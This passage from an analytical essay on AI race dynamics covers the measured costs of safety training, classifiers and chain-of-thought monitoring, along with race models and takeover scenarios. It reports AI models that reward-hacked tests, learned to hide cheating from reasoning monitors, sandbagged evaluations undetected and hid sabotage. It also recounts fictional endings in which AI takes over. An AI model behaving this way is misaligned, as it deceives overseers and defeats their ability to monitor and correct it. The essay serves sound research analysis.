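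They also disagreed about how much harder it is to kill nearly everybody than to kill most people. Barak thought that killing 99% of people might be ten times as hard as killing 90%, while Greenblatt thought it was more like twice as hard. Greenblatt added that an AI would not have to kill everyone to take over. If an AI with 0.1% of the world's resources destroyed 99.95% of the rest, it would have twice as much as all the survivors together.

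Another critic emphasized that defenders have to deal with every dangerous technology in time. If ten such technologies appear within a few years, and defenders have a 95% chance of being ready for each, their chance of being ready for all ten is only about 60%. The critic accepted that the resources needed for defence are usually finite, but thought they could still be beyond a civilization's reach. People in 1825 could not have stopped an asteroid, although doing so is possible in principle. The pandemic also supports Barak less than it first appears to. One commenter pointed out that governments' measures worked only because the disease was not more deadly, and that the world spent far more on fighting it than somebody would need to create a similar one.

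Barak's argument also requires most of the powerful AI to be aligned. One participant agreed that the vulnerable world hypothesis is probably false and that a world with mostly aligned AI would probably be fine, but he didn't expect to live in one. He argued that misaligned AI is easier to build, so the most powerful AIs at any given time will be misaligned. Barak answered that alignment makes AI more useful, which gives companies a reason to spend money on it. This disagreement is about the development gap, so evidence about attack and defence can't resolve it.

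### Why biology is harder to defend

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but biology seems unlikely to meet their conditions the way software does. A software company can repair a flaw and send the update to millions of machines at almost no cost. Nobody can update the human immune system this way. A vaccine comes closest, but people have to design, test and manufacture it, then give it to one person at a time. It usually protects against only one disease, so an attacker can switch to another.

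AI may also help attackers and defenders unequally. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a weaker one. In computing, a tool that finds flaws for attackers can also show defenders what to repair. Failure also does more harm in biology, because deaths are permanent, while a company with good backups can restore its systems after an attack. And because a disease spreads by itself, a single release could do as much harm as hundreds of separate attacks.

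However, defenders can also keep diseases out of the body instead of relying on repairing it. Air filters and masks can block many diseases at once, including new ones. Bostrom suggests having a small number of closely monitored companies supply DNA, instead of letting anyone buy a machine to make it. An attacker would then have to get past the supplier as well as solve the scientific problem. But Greenblatt thinks that in the worst cases, biological defence might require everyone to live in conditions like those of a high-security laboratory. Even the milder measures take time to put in place, and AI can't speed them up as easily as it can a search for flaws.

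### How long the protection gap might last

In computing, the evidence suggests that AI becomes able to attack and to find the flaws that need repair at about the same time, since one model can do both. In the formula for the protection gap, *R* is therefore close to 1 for finding flaws. The remaining gap is mostly the time people need for repairs, and early access can cover some or all of it. The gap may be only days for a browser that updates itself, but it could be years for an old power station. Nobody has measured the gap in computing or biology, but it is probably longer in biology, because protection takes more steps and may also require more ability.

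None of this evidence compares the time it takes to build safe and unsafe AI. The time OpenAI took to develop GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't depend on whether someone later uses it to break into a hospital's network or to find the network's weak points before attackers do.

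## The measured cost of safety training and safeguards in language models

Safety training and safeguards can reduce a language model's abilities, increase the computing power it needs, make it refuse legitimate requests, and delay its developer. Developers have measured some of these effects. They have measured delay the least, though it is the only one that is itself a development gap. The other three can also cause delay, because a developer whose model has lost ability or needs more computing power may have to wait for further progress before it catches up.

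### Lost ability in the first models trained on human feedback

GPT-3 lost some of its ability when OpenAI trained it to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for the training process that Leike describes. The resulting model, InstructGPT, did worse than GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, and on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick how a passage continues. It was also worse at translating French into English.

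The new training did nothing to preserve these skills, so Ouyang and colleagues mixed in some of GPT-3's original training, in which the model predicts ordinary text. This reduced the losses on every test without making the answers less popular. The model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still lagged on the other three tests. They also tried a simpler method, penalizing the model more heavily for departing from its starting point, but this made it worse at the new task and never fully restored its reading scores.

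People preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had examples to imitate. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT's answers, though that model was less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. The two main training runs for the largest InstructGPT used about 1.8% as much computation as GPT-3's original training.

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the effect of this training on ability depended on the size of the model. Small models did worse on many kinds of tests. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, did better than versions without the training when given no examples to follow, and equally well when given examples. Models already specialized in code became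 better at programming. Bai and colleagues warn that researchers who study only small models could reach the wrong conclusion. A few months earlier, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) had found in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that milder methods also did not harm large models.

These results are weaker evidence about a race than they seem, because a developer who cut corners on safety would still want most of the same training. InstructGPT was trained mainly to be useful, and when people asked it for toxic text, it produced much more than GPT-3 did. Bai and colleagues did train their models to be harmless, but they mainly compared them with a raw model trained for neither helpfulness nor harmlessness, whereas a rival who cut corners would train for helpfulness alone.

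Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. When Bai and colleagues trained a model to judge which of two answers was more helpful, it did much worse than chance at judging which was more harmless, and vice versa. Larger models were better at learning both. The comparison with a raw model therefore shows that training for both aims together can improve ability, but not how much harmlessness training alone reduces it.

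### Safety training for reasoning models

Later work found much larger losses in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and trained it on 1,000 harmful questions with suitable responses. They compared the SafeChain dataset, which contains long reasoning, with DirectRefusal, which contains a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal.

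| Model | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain as well | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal as well | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it also erased all the model's gains from reasoning training. The safety training took only ten minutes on eight chips, or fifteen with SafeChain, but no developer would release the DirectRefusal model as a reasoning model.

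Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training in this way. But they trained the model for five passes over harmful questions alone, without mixing in ordinary problems, as OpenAI had done with InstructGPT. A model that sees only short reasoning and refusals may well learn to reason briefly about everything.

The results also varied between models. Training on SafeChain lowered the score of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek by only one percentage point on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Huang and colleagues suspect that the loss was small because the SafeChain examples, written by another DeepSeek model, resembled the reasoning this model already produced. Its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%, a smaller drop than for the first model. A third model, LIMO, lost eight points on GPQA, and its harmful answers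 rose slightly.

Huang and colleagues treat a question asking for "the f word" in Spanish as harmful. Before safety training, the model worked out the answer at length. After safety training with SafeChain, it still offered vulgar words but could no longer find the right one, so the result is hard to describe as trading ability for safety.

### Methods that aim for little or no loss

Researchers disagree about whether some loss is inevitable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as an inevitable loss, and notes that methods for reducing it still left a slight one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviewed evidence from several kinds of study and found that it did not justify assuming the loss is unavoidable.

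Much of the recent work treats the loss as forgetting. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as:

tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax on reasoning similarly, and the tax can be zero if the model reasons at least as well after safety training. Its method first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects training examples of moderate difficulty and rewards answers that a program can verify. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several other approaches, including one that freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning so that safety training can't change them. Another uses safety examples with shorter reasoning, which can apparently improve the trade-off between safety and reasoning. Length can't be the only factor,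 though, because DirectRefusal had very short reasoning and did the most damage.

Developers can also start aligning a model earlier. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to the data a model first learns from, so that it is already better aligned when later training begins. The effect on general ability appeared to be marginal. The method needs no new algorithm and fits into existing training, which should also keep any delay short.

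In a race, the relevant loss is the best score a developer could reach without a safety requirement minus the best score it could reach with one, given the same resources. The definition above therefore subtracts from the wrong score for this purpose. Huang and colleagues probably overstate this loss because they tested a crude method that a serious developer would improve. Bai and colleagues may understate it because their raw model is a weaker competitor than a model trained only to be helpful.

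### Filters, computing power and refused requests

A developer can avoid retraining the model by adding a separate AI, called a classifier, that blocks dangerous exchanges. The model keeps its abilities, but the classifier uses computing power and sometimes blocks harmless requests.

Anthropic built a system to stop its Claude models from helping with weapons of mass destruction. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. The increase in refusals was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's article of the same name.

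Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the computation needed for safeguards in three steps. They first replaced separate checks of the request and the answer with a classifier that reads both together. Next, they had a classifier that uses little computation screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to a better one. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces inside its network while writing the answer. The probe adds almost no computation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

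| System | Computing overhead (older system = 100) | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older system, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a final overhead of about 1% of the compute needed to run the model. This agrees with the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% overhead is about 0.8%.

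The improvement in refusals is less certain. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the drop is only about a third when compared with the rebuilt older system, which refused 0.073% of requests. Adding the probe, the last change, cut computation by a factor of eight but slightly increased refusals.

A refusal rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, though the refusals are unlikely to be spread evenly. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did. If scientists in sensitive fields sent 1% of all requests and received all the refusals, the system would refuse 5% of their requests. That might drive some of them to a competitor. The filter doesn't have to slow the developer's own research, because the developer can exempt its staff.

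### What it costs to keep reasoning readable

A reasoning model's written working, or chain of thought, can reveal misbehaviour that doesn't show in its final answer. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues studied an OpenAI model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training, for example by ending a program before all the tests had run. A monitoring AI that read the model's reasoning caught 95% of two common kinds of cheating, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only the model's actions and final answers.

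Baker and colleagues used such a monitor in training, penalizing a less advanced model whenever its reasoning included thoughts of cheating. At first the model became more capable and cheated no more than a model trained without the penalty. With further training, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers not to train strongly against the chain of thought, even if this means a slightly weaker model or higher running costs, a sacrifice they call a *monitorability tax*.

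For *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI trained a family of models, the largest using about a hundred times as much computing as the smallest. It found that a developer could often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model is easier to monitor and almost as capable. The tax in this case is the extra computing it needs for each answer. The smaller model may also take longer to answer, which OpenAI did not consider. Because OpenAI trained each model only once, some differences between them may be due to chance.

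At that time, ordinary training did not seem to be making reasoning unreadable. *Monitoring Monitorability* found no lasting decline in monitorability in two large reinforcement-learning runs at OpenAI, though it warns that limits on length reward a model for compressing its reasoning. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded a model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. The reasoning became much shorter, and some of it eventually consisted of filler words such as "Weasel". OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presents models' inability to control what they write in their reasoning as reassuring.

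GPT-6 Astra weakened that reassurance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and could sometimes hide sabotage when OpenAI asked it to. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and that it found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text. But Astra's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

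Forkast attributes the change to "recurrent depth", a design in which the model does more of its reasoning internally instead of in text. OpenAI's overview doesn't mention this, so the cause is uncertain. If Forkast is right, keeping the reasoning readable would have meant giving up a method that presumably made the model better or cheaper.

OpenAI says Astra is better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But it could get fewer flags either because it misbehaves less or because the monitor misses more of its misbehaviour. If a monitor catches 90% of one model's misdeeds and 45% of another's, the second model gets half as many flags even if both misbehave equally often. Astra also stayed within its limits better in other tests, so the improvement may well be real, but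 the flags alone aren't enough to tell how large it is.

OpenAI now also monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers have it use tools. The company says this has a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure. A classifier may need less compute as engineers improve it, but monitoring may need more if models reveal less in their reasoning.

### Converting extra computing into delay

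A simple calculation can turn computing overhead into time, if computing power is all that a project is waiting for. Let available computing grow by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years it has grown by a factor of *g*^*t*. A safe project that needs an extra fraction *x* of computing can match its rival when *g*^*t* = 1 + *x*, which gives:

delay in years = ln(1 + *x*) / ln(*g*)

| Extra computing | Delay if computing grows fivefold a year | Delay if it doubles each year |
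|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 5 days |
| 25% | 7 weeks | 17 weeks |
| 100% | 5 months | 12 months |
| 900% | 17 months | 40 months |

By this measure, the classifiers' overhead fell from almost seven weeks to about two days. Yudkowsky's estimate of 50% more time would add six months to a one-year project. If available computing grows fivefold a year, safety would have to raise the computing requirement by 124% to cause that much delay, far more than any of the overheads above. The same overhead causes a longer delay when computing grows more slowly. If available computing grew by only 20% a year, a project that needed 25% more would have to wait about fifteen months.

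Converting computing into delay gives badly misleading answers when something other than computing is holding up the project. InstructGPT's main training runs used 1.8% as much computing as GPT-3's, which corresponds to a delay of four days. But Leike reports that the whole process took nine months. It took that long because it depended on human work and on steps done in order. Repeating steps can be much faster. Bai and colleagues, for example, updated their models with new human feedback about once a week. But a developer that needs a new kind of test may again need months.

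Even the seven weeks for the first classifiers overestimates the development delay. The overhead applies to running a finished model, so it slows the training of the next one only if both use the same computers. If half of a developer's computing serves customers, a 23.7% overhead on that half raises its total computing needs by about 12%, which corresponds to a delay of three and a half weeks. There may be no delay if the developer has spare computers or can charge customers for the extra cost.

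Monitoring can affect development more directly when AI does the research. If every research agent needs a second AI to watch it, and the pair uses 25% more computing than the agent alone, the same amount of computing supports fewer research agents. Waiting for the monitor's approval adds a delay that the formula doesn't include.

The formula can't use a test score, so to estimate the delay from lost ability, one would first have to find out how much more training it takes to regain the lost points. If a safe model needs 25% more training compute to match its rival, the seven-week figure applies. If no amount of extra training closes the difference, the delay has no limit.

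### How much the low costs prove

These measurements support the optimists in one respect, because the burden of safety methods often shrinks once engineers work on them. OpenAI recovered most of the ability that InstructGPT had lost, and Anthropic cut the overhead of its classifiers by more than 90% in about a year. Ouyang and colleagues call training on human feedback a "low-tax alignment technique". Bai and colleagues' answer to whether it harms large models' abilities is "an almost-categorical no". OpenAI also reports that Astra handles dangerous requests more safely than Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones, so safety doesn't always have to reduce helpfulness.

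The objection is that these methods make products behave well but have not been shown to align a system far more capable than the people overseeing it. Human feedback depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. Even on tasks they could understand, OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. They would have much more trouble judging a design for a new computer chip, and an AI trained on their judgments might learn to produce designs that merely look good. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their work doesn't directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems, though they expect it to contribute to methods that do.

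Some critics doubt that the training works even now. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that an AI agent acts safely only if it does the task, stays within its authority and resists attempts to take control of it. The usual tests check whether a model refuses or complies, so they would miss an agent that correctly agrees to tidy a customer's account but then deletes it without permission. The paper argues that training can teach a model only superficial signs of safety if the model's input doesn't include what its user intended or authorized. It also cites a case in which a model trained to resist attacks was less safe than the original.

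If that is right, a low alignment tax may come from training that does something other than align the model. *EvalSafetyGap* reviews a related hypothesis, that some safety training affects a model's refusals more than its knowledge or reasoning. This could explain why the training reduces ability so little. The evidence from some models fits the hypothesis, but *EvalSafetyGap* cautions that it doesn't show that safety is merely a filter added at the end.

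The critics have not shown that stronger safety methods must impose a heavy burden. Earlier systems give developers a chance to find less burdensome methods, and automated alignment research may speed up the search. But a falling burden from today's safeguards doesn't predict the burden from safeguards that a more capable AI would need. Reading a model's reasoning was an easy way to detect misbehaviour while models happened to reason in plain language. If reasoning that people can't read ever let a rival reach the same ability with a tenth of the computing, a project that insisted on readable reasoning would be seventeen months behind, even if its computing grew fivefold a year.

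## Races in which the leader can spend its lead on safety

A project that loses seventeen months by insisting on readable reasoning can still finish first if it started eighteen months ahead. Whether a development gap matters therefore depends on the *lead*, the time by which the foremost developer is ahead of the next:

time to spare = lead − development gap

Suppose the leader could finish in twelve months by skipping safety work, and its nearest rival needs eighteen. The lead is six months. If safety work adds four months, the leader has a safe system two months before the rival has any system. If it adds eight, the rival finishes two months before the leader.

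If safety takes Yudkowsky's minimum of half as much time again, a six-month lead covers the extra time only if less than about a year of work remains, and a one-month lead only if less than about two months remain. Finishing first also helps only if the safe AI can then protect people from an unsafe one that arrives soon after it.

### Racing to the precipice

A leader may have time for safety and still not use it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety competing teams would choose. Each team in their model has an ability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score builds the first AI:

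score = *c* − *s*

The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so the chance of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival, so a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its own level of safety.

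Suppose every team knows every other team's ability, and the leader is 0.3 ahead of the next team. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by dropping its own safety below *s* − 0.3, which is then also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win and its enmity is 0.5, it can expect 0.5*s*. It prefers to let the leader win as long as 0.5*s* is at least *s* − 0.3, or in other words as long as *s* is no more than 0.6. The general rule, up to a maximum of 1, is:

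leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity

With an enmity of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, which equals its lead, and the chance of disaster is 70%. With an enmity of 0.5, it can maintain a level of 0.6, twice its lead, and the chance falls to 40%. The second team could still overtake it by taking enough risk, but prefers not to. A careful leader can therefore sometimes win even when its precautions set it back by more than its lead.

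The table applies the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* with *μ* = 2, so differences in ability can be up to twice as large as the advantage from dropping every precaution.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
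| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44.4% | 45.2% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 66.7% | 67.2% |

When everyone knows every team's ability, adding teams makes disaster more likely because the best two tend to be closer in ability. The best team's average lead is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

More surprisingly, knowing the teams' abilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows nothing about anyone's ability can't tell whether cutting safety would win it the race or only endanger a victory it would have had anyway. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose by cutting safety, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to drop precautions to stay ahead.

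Both patterns have exceptions. When teams know only their own ability, with enmity at 0.5 and *μ* at 4, going from two teams to five slightly lowers the chance of disaster, from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to come first when there are more teams. Where ability matters little and enmity is low, it can also be safer for teams to know each other's ability than for each to know only its own.

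### Where the speed penalty comes from

Armstrong and colleagues subtract precautions from a team's score, so every precaution lowers the team's chance of winning. Their model shows what happens in a race if safety slows teams down. It can't be evidence that safety does slow them down, because the model assumes this penalty.

The chance of disaster depends heavily on the size of the penalty for safety. If a team's score is *c* − *ks*, where *k* is the penalty for complete safety, halving *k* has the same effect as doubling *μ*. For two teams with an enmity of 1 that know each other's ability, this reduces the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%. If *k* is zero or negative, no team gains by taking risks, so all of them choose complete safety and the danger disappears, regardless of how many teams there are or how much they dislike one another.

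Later models mostly keep the speed penalty for safety. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers that follow safety procedures incur an extra cost and move at a speed of 1, while those that ignore them move faster. In that model, the risk falls on the developer that takes it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a disaster leaves every firm with nothing, including careful ones. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes safety as a burden on both computing power and time, and argues that American and Chinese developers are already minimizing that burden, since several large laboratories have shut down safety teams. The closures may be evidence of how much developers value safety in a race, but we can't tell from them how many months the teams' work would have taken.

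*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) is more useful here because it lets the performance penalty for safety vary. Developers in its model buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. When the penalty is small, they keep high safety standards even if they are evenly matched. When it is large, a subsidy that brings a weaker developer level with a stronger one backfires, because both then skimp on safety. In this model, a small lead is dangerous only if the penalty is large, which the paper considers the more likely case.

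None of these models makes safety an advantage in the race. But a participant in *ai arms race*, an online discussion of Armstrong and colleagues' paper, suggested that teams may need to be safe in some respects for their AI to be any use in the real world. Suppose that, for this reason, the first 0.4 units of safety don't slow a team down. No team would then choose less than 0.4, and the chance of disaster could never exceed 60%. But reckless teams would take those precautions too, and the leader would still need a lead to add the remaining 0.6 without falling behind.

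### What happens when rivals can respond

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, whereas real developers can slow down, watch their rivals and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily in the background, at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

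In one of their examples, the leader has a capability of 0.20 and the follower has 0.10. Safety knowledge covers capabilities up to 0.20 and advances at half of top speed. If the leader slows to that pace, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the follower then slows down too, both stay safe permanently. But if the follower is going to race whatever happens, slowing down would give the leader only a short period of safety, and it would lose its lead. Its expected profit would be about 1.5% lower than if it raced from the start, so it doesn't slow down.

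Which of these happens depends partly on the risk. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Fudenberg and Koh reduce the risk of racing to a single rate, the effective hazard, and compare it with two thresholds:

lower threshold = (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

upper threshold = (1 − *g*)*α*

When the effective hazard is below the lower threshold, two evenly matched firms with safety knowledge cannot sustain a permanently safe pace. When it is above the upper threshold, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. Between the thresholds, either a safe pace or constant racing can persist. The example above falls in this range because its effective hazard is 0.9, and the thresholds are 0.5 and 1 when *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5.

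The term 1 − *g* is the speed that a firm gives up by staying safe, so it is much like the alignment tax. If safety knowledge advanced at 90% of top speed instead of half, the thresholds would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and a much smaller risk would make restraint worthwhile. If safety knowledge starts out far behind, the leader keeps racing, because it would lose too much by waiting for that knowledge to catch up.

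Information also has a different effect once rivals can respond. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest models, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model in which a firm that stops cannot restart. Neither firm goes beyond a certain point if each sees immediately when the other stops, but both may race until disaster if they find out slowly enough.

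Transparency has a drawback in that model as well. A firm that only half trusts its rival may prefer to wait until it has seen the rival stop. Faster detection reduces the disadvantage of waiting, so a moderate improvement in detection can prevent an early stop that both firms would otherwise have made, though further improvement restores the early stop.

### What a few months would buy

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives illustrative numbers for a similar race. Three racing laboratories that each use half of their computing power for capability research get through takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized their joint interests would lengthen takeoff to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes scenarios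 of AI development, and Gan doesn't present them as estimates.

Gan's formula for arrival dates helps estimate how much a leader can cut its capability research and still arrive first. A laboratory that halves this research, from 50% of its computing power to 25%, arrives after 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is so short because the laboratory's computing power keeps growing, so it has more at each later stage than it would have had at full speed. If it cuts research to 12.5%, it arrives after 26.6 months. A lead of just over four months would be enough for the first cut, and nine months for the second.

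The benefit is also modest. If every laboratory took one month longer than at racing speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%. If a rule made every laboratory spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, instead of a twentieth, they would still race, and the chance would be 54%. One cautious laboratory also achieves little by example, because its rivals slow down less than it does. Gan's results depend heavily on the inputs, but they illustrate how a leader can finish first without having had enough time to make its system safe.

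### When many developers are close behind

A leader with two or three rivals can at least watch them. In a scenario Bergal described in March 2020, very many people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build safe AGI, and a careful project would have to beat all of them. Bergal listed conditions that would make this scenario more likely.

No one yet knows whether safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI. Safeguards for present models now add little overhead, but that is little evidence about systems that their overseers can't understand.

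Bergal also thought the scenario more likely if ideas limit progress more than computing power does, since ideas are easier to copy. Both matter at present. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional story about the arrival of superhuman AI, with notes on the evidence behind it. The notes attribute about half of current progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power. Training a leading model often costs more than $100 million, according to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. That keeps almost everybody out of the front of the race.

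Bergal's scenario also requires that the computing power available to individuals grows quickly, and that unsafe AGI is a more straightforward extension of existing techniques than safe AGI. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of running a model of given ability falls about fiftyfold a year. The estimate doesn't cover training, but somebody who can't afford to train a model can download one that a company has published and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Very many people could then have a dangerous system even though only a few companies can build one, and these conditions are easier to meet than Bergal's.

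Her remaining condition is that organizations can't keep software secret for long. In 2020 she attributed this to researchers' strong norms of openness, and thought a secretive organization would have trouble recruiting. Those norms have since weakened at the largest companies. For example, Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment.

Theft can shrink a company's lead without changing the development gap. The leading company in *AI 2027*, the fictional OpenBrain, can keep out ordinary criminals but not a determined government. Kokotajlo and colleagues suppose that China could speed up its research by nearly 50% by stealing one of OpenBrain's models. If that speedup applied to half of a rival's progress, the rival would progress about 25% faster overall. A rival with eighteen months of work left would then finish in 14.4 months, and the lead of a company with twelve months left would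 shrink from six months to 2.4.

### Measuring the present lead

In 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about four months behind the best models of any kind. It also found that a model at the top of its Epoch Capabilities Index stayed there for a median of seven weeks. Bergal's impression that others follow close behind the largest developers still seems right.

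The four-month figure is the gap between two groups of models, and neither figure measures one company's lead over the next. The leading company's nearest rival is probably another company that keeps its models closed, and it may be much less than four months behind.

The seven-week figure can overstate or understate a company's lead. If two equally good companies take turns releasing a slightly better model every seven weeks, each model spends seven weeks at the top, although neither company has a real lead. The index would show the same seven weeks if one company kept replacing its own best model at that rate, even if it were a year ahead of everyone else.

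Both figures also depend on when companies release their models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which was competitive with o1, which OpenAI had released the month before. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the true gap was longer than a month, because OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months and had something similar to R1 some time earlier. The lead that a company could spend on safety is its lead in internal models. Outsiders can't see that lead, and rivals may not be able to either.

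### Stories and plans that use up a lead

*AI 2027* starts with OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind. By mid-2026 in the story, OpenBrain's main Chinese rival is about six months behind. These figures are partly informed guesses and partly choices needed to tell a story.

The story splits into two endings in October 2027, when OpenBrain has reason to think that its most capable model, Agent-4, is misaligned. Its Chinese rival is only about two months behind. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, has a vastly superhuman successor by the end of the year and loses control. AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, returns to an older model and works towards safer ones. It reaches superintelligence in the spring of 2028, four or five months later than in the race ending.

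That delay is more than twice the lead. OpenBrain stays in front because the US government gives it the computing power of its American competitors, so even in the hopeful version of the story, a careful company doesn't win on its lead alone.

The delay would be far longer if people had to do the safety work alone. *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending* quotes OpenBrain's plan, which begins with Safer-1, a model that is still misaligned but that people can control because it reasons in English. AIs then do most of the thinking and all of the programming, while people read the reports, argue about them and decide what is safe. According to the plan, hundreds of the best human researchers would need many years to do the same work without AI. The delay of four or five months therefore rests on the assumption that AI can do most alignment research and that people can check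 it quickly. The experiments by Chen and colleagues lend some support to that assumption, for faults that are easy to measure.

*AI 2027* states that it is a prediction, not a recommendation. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, then a branch with a better outcome. When they published, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median forecasts were later. They thought the final climb past human ability could be up to five times faster or slower than in the story. Neither the scenario nor these forecasts measure a development gap.

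AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), assumes an even smaller lead, with two rivals only one month behind OpenBrain. It assumes a close race because several companies seemed to be competing for first place at the start of 2026, but the one-month figure is again part of a story.

Greenblatt approached the problem from the other side in 2025 and sorted plans by how much time would be available:

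- **Plan A** has a strong international agreement and about ten years.
- **Plan B** has the US government's help but no such agreement, and one to three years.
- **Plan C** has a leading company that is willing to spend most of its own lead, perhaps one to nine months.
- **Plan D** has a company that isn't willing, and a small group of employees who do what they can with almost no extra time.

Greenblatt asks what would be worth doing if a developer had these amounts of time, which is useful even if nobody knows which plan will apply.

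The AI Futures Project has since argued for something like Plan A. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 it called for delaying superintelligence to 2040. In its scenario, according to Rodriguez and Cox, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway AI development and spend a cautious decade on alignment. If the agreement holds, no rival is close enough for the development gap to matter. The proposal sets 2040 as a target, so the date doesn't show how long a safe system must take.

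Plan C is the plan in which a leader has to use some of its lead for safety. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes a detailed draft of this plan, which assumes that a responsible company is one to twelve months ahead. The company keeps making its AIs more capable until they could take over both AI research and safety research, and then pauses. It uses most of its lead to make those AIs trustworthy and keeps some for the AIs to use once they are in charge.

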